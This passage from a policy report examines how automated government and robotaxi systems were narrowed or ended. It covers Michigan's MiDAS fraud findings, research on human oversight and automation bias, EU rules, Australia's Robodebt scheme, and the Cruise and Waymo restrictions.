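Some reversals were due more to a change in the rules than to a closer look at the evidence. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives an interim count of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency reversed 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of those reversals (about 34 per cent of all the cases), the original finding had relied on averaged wages, a practice the US Labor Department had since disallowed. The agency dropped such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers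 were often slow to do, so a few of the people it cleared may have committed fraud.

The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that having a person in the process was not enough when that person applied the same rules to the same averaged wages. Investigators had taken part in 22,589 findings, and the state still withdrew nearly 10,000 of them.

### Life after the reform

The state's reviews stop at August 2015, so they give no error rate for the new process. The nearest figure comes from the year to September 2016, when administrative law judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 per cent of the cases they heard. It is a rough guide because it covers every kind of dispute, not only fraud, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The agency also pointed out that hearings often bring out facts it had not been given.

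Complaints continued even after staff had to review every accusation. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer reported daily calls from people with problems like the earlier ones. One claimant said the state was still deducting money from her benefits after clearing her of fraud.

Claims then surged during the pandemic. The agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022, and closed most of them partly through rules set up in MiDAS, according to state auditors' findings reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. It had paid nothing on nearly 80 per cent of the roughly 800,000 investigations still open. MiDAS could no longer decide on its own that a claimant had committed fraud, but because this restriction covered only the final decision, a flag could still leave a claimant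 without money while the case waited.

Workers also sued the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency for ordering them to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests or appeals. In 2024 a court gave preliminary approval to a $55 million settlement, according to the agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024).

### The courts and the replacement

The main lawsuit over the false accusations took more than eight years. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff, protested a $19,910 bill on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015. That September, it declared the findings against him "null and void" and returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that people in his position could sue the state for damages because no other adequate remedy existed for the violation they alleged.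 Three justices disagreed, and two of them argued that only the legislature could create such a right.

The state agreed to pay $20 million, and the court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people qualified. Tens of thousands of others did not, because the settlement covered only those who had been made to pay, or had lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). By Carr's account, people had also lost homes and cars and gone bankrupt, and a refund does not undo those harms.

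The attempt to hold individuals responsible was less successful. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that Moffet-Massey and another supervisor, Stephen Geskey, were immune from the remaining claims. The court reasoned in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed before they lost any money, and that no earlier case had clearly made such a procedure unlawful. The two supervisors' evidence fits the responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. Moffet-Massey had authority over the system but said she knew of no "issues" with it. Geskey said he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody had listened.

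Michigan finally replaced the system with MiUI on 9 November 2026, and the old online accounts are permanently offline (Daily Press, *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI*, 2026). State officials want to automate standard procedures so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026). That division of work is sensible if the software can identify the complicated claims, but MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as a simple case.

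### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, believes that rules requiring human review often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

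Green argues on empirical grounds that people cannot do what these policies require. They defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. Green also argues that a promise of human review lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm it could not otherwise defend, and shifts blame for errors from the officials who chose the tool and the companies that built it to front-line staff. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the law puts the person in that position.

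He would instead require the agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Michigan partly fits Green's argument. MiDAS stayed in service for more than eleven years after the state stopped trusting it to find fraud, and officials often spoke of restoring public trust. But besides adding human sign-off, the state took away the system's power to decide, and federal regulators banned the averaging that had produced many of the false findings. Those changes addressed the cause of the errors. Michigan would have been a much better example of what Green fears if the agency had adopted CSG's original plan, in which examiners would have reviewed averaged wages and needed permission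 to disagree.

Green's position also faces a practical objection, because a bad algorithm already in use does its damage faster without a human reviewer, and approval before adoption does little for people who already live under one. Green, however, argues that an agency should not be able to use the reviewer as its main argument for having the system, not that algorithms should run unsupervised.

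### What experiments find

Evidence on the empirical claim has grown since Green wrote, and most of it supports him. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest tests, which Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. In the test, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated by gender or was designed to be fair.

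The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less biased with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews afterwards, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. At least in this setting, correcting the recommendations helped more than having a professional check them.

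Wilson and colleagues (2025) found an even stronger influence in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without a simulated AI recommendation. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations, or recommendations with no racial preference. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates in up to 90 per cent of cases. Taking a test of their unconscious associations beforehand made people up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

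In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 2,784 people to versions of a task in which they checked labels suggested by an AI. Having to supply a correction for each rejected suggestion made people more likely to accept wrong ones, because agreeing was less work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An agency that makes its examiners justify every disagreement with the system, but not every agreement, should expect them to accept more of its errors too.

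These are all experiments, in which a wrong answer has no serious consequences. Reviewers of real cases may try harder because the stakes are higher, but they may also have a large backlog and less time for each case.

### Reviewers who did catch errors

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation.

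A later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), compared four years of staff decisions with what the algorithm would have done alone. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points under the algorithm, but was 9 with staff deciding. The smaller gap does not prove that the staff's decisions were more accurate, but it shows that they were doing more than approving the score.

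Unlike the Patriot crews and many of Michigan's investigators, the hotline staff had information of their own. They knew the details of the call and could consider facts that the score left out. An examiner who phones a claimant and asks for weekly payslips is in a similar position.

The administrative law judges who heard appeals in Michigan were already effective reviewers before 2015. They upheld only 8 per cent of fraud findings, according to a state audit cited in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). They worked outside the agency and could hear from the claimant. But appeals resolved only 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 fraud cases from the period, or about 7 per cent. Many people learned of the accusation too late to appeal, and a 2016 audit found that the agency needed to better explain its accusations, according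 to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI. This makes it harder to defend a system by adding a reviewer, because review seems to add most where the machine is worse than the person, which is also where the case for keeping the machine is weakest.

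### Training, independence and surprise tests

Several scholars accept Green's evidence but think that better institutions could make reviewers effective. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assumes that overseers will be fallible or badly motivated, as democratic constitutions assume of politicians. He proposes safeguards such as limited terms, collective decisions, transparency and review by courts. He also distinguishes people whose approval is part of a decision from those who correct it afterwards, because they need different safeguards. In Michigan, an examiner needs time and freedom to disagree, and an appeal judge can help only if the accused person receives the notice.

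Training is the most popular proposal and probably the weakest on its own. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a small randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors could consult a language model's advice on six cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of those cases contained deliberate errors. That group's diagnostic accuracy was about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice. Training on a particular system's known errors, like the incident-based teaching the US Army introduced for Patriot crews, may do better than a general course.

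Making the examiner independent of the agency would remove a conflict of interest. Michigan built MiDAS partly to raise revenue, and an examiner who works for the agency that collects the penalties may hesitate to dismiss its cases. Judges upheld few of the fraud findings they reviewed, which is encouraging for independent review, but they saw only the cases of claimants who had managed to appeal.

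Surprise tests would show whether any of this works. Airport security services already insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. They do this partly because people tend to miss what they rarely see. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

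A benefits agency could do the same by slipping known false accusations into an examiner's queue and counting how many the examiner rejects. The method would work equally well for people who approve the actions of AI agents. However, testers can plant only errors they know about. While Michigan's agency still considered wage averaging valid, it would have marked an examiner wrong for rejecting an accusation based on it.

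### What European law asks of a reviewer

European law relies on human review more explicitly than American law does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

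A token reviewer could satisfy Michigan's ban on findings based "solely" on computer-identified discrepancies. European data-protection law also uses the word "solely", and guidelines from the data-protection authorities try to prevent the same problem. They say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the computer's result does not count. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

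The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

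These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias will achieve much. The requirement falls mainly on the provider, although the bias also depends on workload and incentives at the organisation using the system. It would also be hard to prove that an overseer was unaware. They suggest that technical standards should draw on research into how people work with AI. A requirement to measure how many planted errors reviewers catch would be easier to enforce.

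Article 14 of the AI Act might not apply to a European version of MiDAS. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and MiDAS, which the district court called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", worked from the agency's own decision rules. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, because it covers automated decisions about people however simple the software is.

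## Robodebt in Australia: narrowed twice, then ended

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used annual tax records between 2015 and 2019 to bill hundreds of thousands of people for welfare they had supposedly received in error. The scheme's method of estimating each person's fortnightly income was unlawful and often wrong. The government first narrowed the scheme in 2017, when it made the system easier to use and gave some of the work back to staff, but kept the income estimates. It narrowed the scheme again in November 2019, when it stopped billing people on the estimates alone, and closed it seven months later.

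### How averaging creates a debt

Unemployment and student benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office normally holds only an annual total from each employer. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by income averaging, which divides the total evenly among the fortnights in the period of work the employer reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses the job, claims benefits from January to June, and correctly reports that she has no income. If her tax record shows the job as lasting all year, averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 in each. She then seems to have failed to report A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits.

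Under simplified benefit rules, a recipient gets A$500 a fortnight, can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for each further dollar she earns. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would then cut the payment by A$450. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, and a 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

The false debt in this example depends on the employer's dates. If the employer had reported that the job ended in December, averaging would not have assigned any income to the second half of the year. But *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) explains that employers' dates were often unreliable. A student who worked for two weeks in each holiday could appear to have worked continuously. Richard Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.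 One woman told his office that she had left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there all year. The government billed her for A$5,874.53, which it later reduced to zero.

Even with the right dates, averaging misstates the income of anyone whose hours vary, and can make a debt too small or too large. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, told Glenn that it had never modelled how often each happened. But it knew the method was unreliable. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

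### The recipient had to disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, the department used tax data mainly to decide whom to investigate. The data showed about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the ones that seemed most serious, about 20,000. They asked the recipient for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Their guidelines allowed averaging only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

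Under Robodebt the tax figure became the main evidence of income, and the department could act on it even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. This was the largest of five changes from earlier practice that the royal commission identified, in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department stopped asking employers for records and instead wrote to recipients, telling them to explain the discrepancy online. It averaged the income of those who did not reply, left gaps in their answers, or accepted the annual total, which was often correct for the year as a whole.

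The department planned about 783,000 of these reviews for 2016–17, nearly 40 times the old number. It could plan so many because recipients now did the work. They had to find payslips for jobs they had held up to five or six years earlier, sometimes with firms that had since closed. The tax office asks people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. The department went ahead even though about 60 per cent of recipients in a 2015 pilot had not responded at all.

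Staff had also lost much of their ability to catch mistakes. In January 2017, a whistle-blower alleged that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence a person had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the whistle-blower's claims as incorrect, but it introduced a manual check. The royal commission took this as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

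### Advice that Cabinet did not see

An official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy, objected to averaging before the scheme began. In November 2014 the official wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's lawyers gave similar advice.

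Officials at Human Services took the references to averaging out of the proposal rather than drop the idea or ask Parliament to change the law. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that the government would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The committee approved the proposal as a measure for the 2015–16 budget.

### The first narrowing: a better system for the same rule

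Complaints mounted in December 2016, a few months after the full online version began, and Glenn's office started to investigate. The department made most of its changes in January and February 2017, during the investigation and partly in response to it.

The department added a telephone number to its letters, which had previously told people to go online. It began using registered post and trying to phone people who had not replied. Recipients got 28 days to reply from when they received the letter, instead of 21 days from its date, and could use bank statements if they had no payslips. The department stopped automatically adding the 10 per cent penalty for people who responded, and said it would pause debt recovery during an internal review. Staff took over complicated or disputed cases, and had to carry out a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging.

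Some of this reduced the system's authority, and it must have spared some people a debt they did not owe. One security guard accepted the tax office's figure online because it was the right total for the year, without realising that the system would average it. He received a debt of A$3,777.43, which the department cut to zero after he gave more detail. A clearer screen might have prevented this. In six of the complaints that Glenn describes, reassessments reduced debts totalling about A$20,600 to about A$1,700. People who complained to an Ombudsman are not a fair sample, but their cases show how much difference real pay records could make.

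The woman in the worked example would also have had a better chance in 2017 if she could find her payslips or bank statements. If she couldn't, she would have received a registered letter, a phone call and more time, and then the same false debt. Better letters and a better website could not change what the department accepted as evidence. The manual step would not have helped her much either, because the employee doing it was still allowed to treat an average as proof.

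Glenn made eight recommendations in April 2017, and the department accepted them all. He wanted it to use its powers to obtain records for people who had tried and failed to get them, and to think harder about the risk of overcharging. He did not recommend ending averaging, but he did recommend that letters explain it and warn that averaged debts "may be less accurate". Rachel Siewert, a Greens senator, complained that the government was "tinkering around the edges" while averaging continued (Australian Greens' *Ombudsman report shows huge flaws remain with automated debt recovery system* (2017)).

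Later figures support her view. From 2017–18 to 2019–20, the department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debt calculations. Other results improved somewhat. About 48 per cent of people who received a first letter under the revised system did not end up with a debt, compared with about 20 per cent of completed reviews in late 2016. The first figure includes people whose reviews were unfinished, so the two are not directly comparable, but it is plausible that more people were managing to explain themselves. Existing debts stayed in force unless the recipient got them reassessed.

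### How the Ombudsman's report became a defence

Glenn wrote that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". This is a very weak standard, because the A$6,435 bill in the example would also meet it if the department had only an annual total and a wrong end date. In the same report, he explained that benefits depend on fortnightly income and that annual tax data lacks the detail to assess them, but he did not say whether using that data was lawful.

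The report included a letter from the head of Social Services saying that the scheme met legislative requirements, and both departments kept quoting it. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used the report to deflect criticism, although he knew that it did not answer the basic objections. His successor, Michael Keenan, received a briefing that overstated Glenn's findings. The royal commission concluded that the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" (The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) still summarised the report as a finding that the system complied with the law.

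Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from Glenn's office. On 1 March 2017 it handed that advice over, along with newer advice defending averaging as a last resort, and falsely explained that Human Services had changed its plans to meet the earlier concerns. The royal commission found that this misled Glenn. It also found that he should have recognised the doubt about legality himself and obtained, or recommended, outside legal advice. Both findings seem fair, since by then he had two opinions that were hard to reconcile.

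The royal commission accepted that Tudge had partly wanted to make the system work better. It found that his changes, including the manual step, were also meant to repair the scheme's public image and keep its fundamental features from open scrutiny. This is close to the legitimacy repair that Beelitz and Merkl-Davies describe, in which an organisation visibly corrects a small part of what it does and protects the rest.

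Legal warnings continued. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed the rule. Terry Carney, a law professor who had decided some of these cases, published an article in 2018 arguing that the debts lacked legal proof. In August that year a private law firm sent draft advice on the question to Social Services, which paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised.

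The Ombudsman's office had a second chance to question the scheme's legality in 2019, when it checked whether the department had carried out the recommendations. The new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, drafted a section on legality but removed it after Renée Leon, who by then headed Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". The royal commission found her statement misleading. In the published report, announced by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019), the office praised "significant progress". It was reasonable to measure progress on the recommendations, but none of them dealt with whether the debts were lawful.

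### The second narrowing and the end

Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in court in February 2019, and Deanna Amato challenged hers in June. The government tried to resolve both cases without a ruling on averaging, starting by recalculating Masterton's debt five days after she filed. But the cases also led it to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who said in September that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. Another lawyer advised in October that the government had no arguable defence to Amato's claim.

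On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income. This second narrowing changed the rule that had produced the false debts. A discrepancy in the tax data could still prompt questions, but the department needed other evidence before it could send a bill. The announcement did not cancel existing debts or refund what people had paid.

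Later that month the government conceded Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister whose government was elected in 2022, presents this ruling as what ended the scheme. In 2020 the previous government agreed to cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging and refund the money. The scheme closed on 30 June.

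### People, debts and dollars

Accounts of Robodebt give different totals, partly because they count different groups. The royal commission counted people who received refunds, while the 2022 government's figure of "more than 500,000 victims" is broader.

| What the figure covers | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts the government wrote off | A$1.751 billion | More than 400,000 |
| Refunds of money people had paid | A$746 million | About 381,000 |
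| First class action settlement, paid in 2022 | About A$112 million | Not stated |
| Second settlement, approved in 2026 | A$475 million | About 125,000 registered |

The first two amounts probably overlap, so they should not be added. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives totals of A$1.73 billion and more than 400,000 people for all the unlawful debts, so the write-off total seems to include debts that people had already paid in full or in part.

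The government settled the first class action in November 2020, the day the trial was due to start. SBS reported that the claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024 because it had not taken account of what the royal commission later uncovered. The Federal Court of Australia approved a new agreement on 23 June 2026. It includes A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, which bring the total to the A$548.5 million given in the court's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

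Shared equally, the A$475 million would be A$3,800 for each registered claimant, although actual payments will vary. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and from mid-2028 to pay people who chose an individual assessment.

The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is roughly the sum of the write-offs, the two settlements and the latest costs. If the figure was calculated that way, most of it is money the government never had a right to.

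### Who answered for it

The royal commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and was confident that these were not the only such tragedies. Its 57 recommendations include publishing the rules that automated systems apply, creating a body to audit those systems, attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, and giving officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). These measures address the reasons a false rule stayed in use for so long, which better letters could not do.

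In a sealed chapter, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister.

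It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because important admissions they had made to investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Still, this is more individual accountability than in Michigan, where an appeals court held two supervisors immune from the claims against them.

### Whether an earlier correction would have been enough

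The royal commission thought that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the beginning of 2017. Either would have been better than what happened, but only the revision would have been a partial rollback.

There is a strong case for correcting Robodebt's rule of evidence, which could have made the scheme lawful without ending data-matching. Averaging is not always illegal, and the royal commission accepted it where other evidence showed that the result matched a person's actual income, for example if the recipient confirmed that their pay had been steady. The department could have kept using tax data to find discrepancies and required payslips or payroll records before it raised a debt. Michigan did something similar when it stopped relying on averaged wages but kept MiDAS.

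It would, however, have required the government to give up most of what made Robodebt attractive. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, staff would have needed about 43 years. More staff or better access to payroll data would have shortened this but cost money, and many of the remaining cases would have produced small debts or none. The promised savings depended on treating a person's failure to respond as proof of a debt. The government stopped doing this in November 2019, and the scheme ended seven months later.

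It is harder to say how far the first narrowing delayed justice. Averaging continued for two years and nine months after the February 2017 changes, and officials used the improvements and Glenn's report to argue that the problems were under control. But they also concealed legal advice, left adverse tribunal decisions unanswered and tried to avoid a court ruling. They might have defended an unchanged system just as stubbornly, and recipients would still have been getting letters without a phone number. The concealment probably did more than the better letters to prolong the scheme, but the letters made the concealment easier to sustain, because ministers could point to real improvements whenever someone asked about the law.

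Changing the rule in early 2017 would have prevented most of the later false debts, but the government would still have needed to reopen the cases of people the department had already billed and refund them. The second narrowing also left out people who had already been billed, and the government took until 2020 to fix that.

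## Robotaxis: Cruise's halved fleet and Waymo's school bus recall

A company that needs to narrow a robotaxi service can run fewer cars, keep them off certain roads or off all roads at certain hours, rewrite the software, or put a driver back in. It can't ask the driver to pay closer attention, as Tesla did, because robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed in August 2023 to run half as many cars in San Francisco, and GM closed the service 16 months later. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, refused in November 2025 to take its cars off the road in Austin, Texas, during the hours school buses were running. It relied on a software update instead, and its cars kept passing stopped buses for months.

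### Half the cars in San Francisco

On 10 August 2023 a state commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The next day nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped in the middle of a two-block stretch and held up traffic, Mission Local (2023) reported. Early on 16 August several Cruise cars blocked a garbage truck and kept it from backing up. On the night of 17 August a fire engine answering a call hit a Cruise car that had entered an intersection on a green light. The car's passenger went to hospital with injuries that were not severe.

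Cruise blamed an awkward intersection, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. Buildings hid the fire engine until it was very close, and its path was harder to predict because it had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light. The car braked but could not avoid the collision.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise immediately agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night until the DMV had finished investigating and Cruise had taken "appropriate corrective actions".

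A smaller fleet reduces the total number of accidents but not the risk per mile. Suppose Cruise's cars had one serious collision every 200,000 miles and drove 20,000 miles a day in total. The city could expect a collision every ten days, or every twenty days with half the fleet. But a passenger in one of the remaining cars would face the same risk as before, and so would a cyclist riding next to it.

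Cruise said its cars had encountered emergency vehicles in the city more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of the year, or about 800 times a day. At half the mileage, cars running the same software would still have about 400 encounters a day. The cap also allowed three times as many cars at night as during the day, and the fire engine collision had happened at night.

Halving a fleet may reduce some kinds of harm by more than half. Six stalled cars are easier to drive around than twelve, and the city's firefighters and police have fewer of them to deal with at once. The cap also gave the DMV time to investigate. Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's board of supervisors, welcomed it as an admission that the technology was "not ready for prime time", while Cruise maintained that its cars made the roads safer overall. The cap still allowed 50 cars by day and 150 at night,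 which was too many if Peskin was right, and it replaced safer cars with more dangerous ones if Cruise was right. Halving a fleet makes most sense when a regulator doesn't yet know which side is right and expects to find out soon.

### The crash in October

On 2 October 2023, while the cap was still in force, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

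Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, but this car was responding to a kind of crash that had not happened, much as MCAS had responded to a nonexistent stall. Every car in the fleet had the same routine, so halving the fleet made it less likely that a Cruise car would be on that street but could not change what the car did there.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, citing safety concerns, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. It said Cruise had shown DMV officials the video only up to the first stop, and that they had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play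 officials the whole video, that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

Cruise's written reports were harder to excuse. In 2024 the company agreed to a $1.5 million settlement with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, over incomplete reports of the crash. It then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and paid another $500,000.

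### Safety, trust and money

The driving fault was fairly easy to correct. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. This was a narrow fix for a known fault, as Boeing's had been, and the DMV might have accepted it within months if that had been the only problem.

Trust was harder to restore, and the DMV needed it because it relied on Cruise's data and video to decide whether a limit was working and when to lift it. It could hardly supervise even a smaller fleet run by a company it did not believe. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed several other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it returned to the roads in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with a human driver behind the wheel. This limit was much stricter than the cap, since a person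 could intervene in every car, but paying a driver in each car removes the main commercial reason for building a driverless taxi.

In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and resources needed to expand it and growing competition. No regulator had ordered Cruise to close. Ford and Volkswagen had shut down their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable crash, so GM might have given up on Cruise even without the crash.

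But the three causes are connected. Cruise earned nothing from driverless rides for more than a year while Waymo expanded, and Cruise's conduct after the crash probably prolonged that period more than the software fault did. The crash alone would probably not have ended the company.

### Getting out of the bus's way

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its far side while students were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases.

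Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software included features to stop the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Like the Cruise car that pulled over in San Francisco, it applied a rule about getting out of the way when it needed to stay still.

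Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated every affected car so that staying still for a school bus took priority over making way for it. On 10 December it filed recall 25E084, which covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the update. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

Phil Koopman, the safety engineer who also criticised Tesla's recall, doubts this account. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that in many of the videos the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, so they can't have stopped and then changed course. The dates also raise doubts. Waymo says the behaviour began with the August release, but Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If some of the cars passed buses for another reason, the update could have worked as designed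 without fixing the whole problem.

### The limit that Waymo refused

The Austin Independent School District asked for an activation limit. Its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

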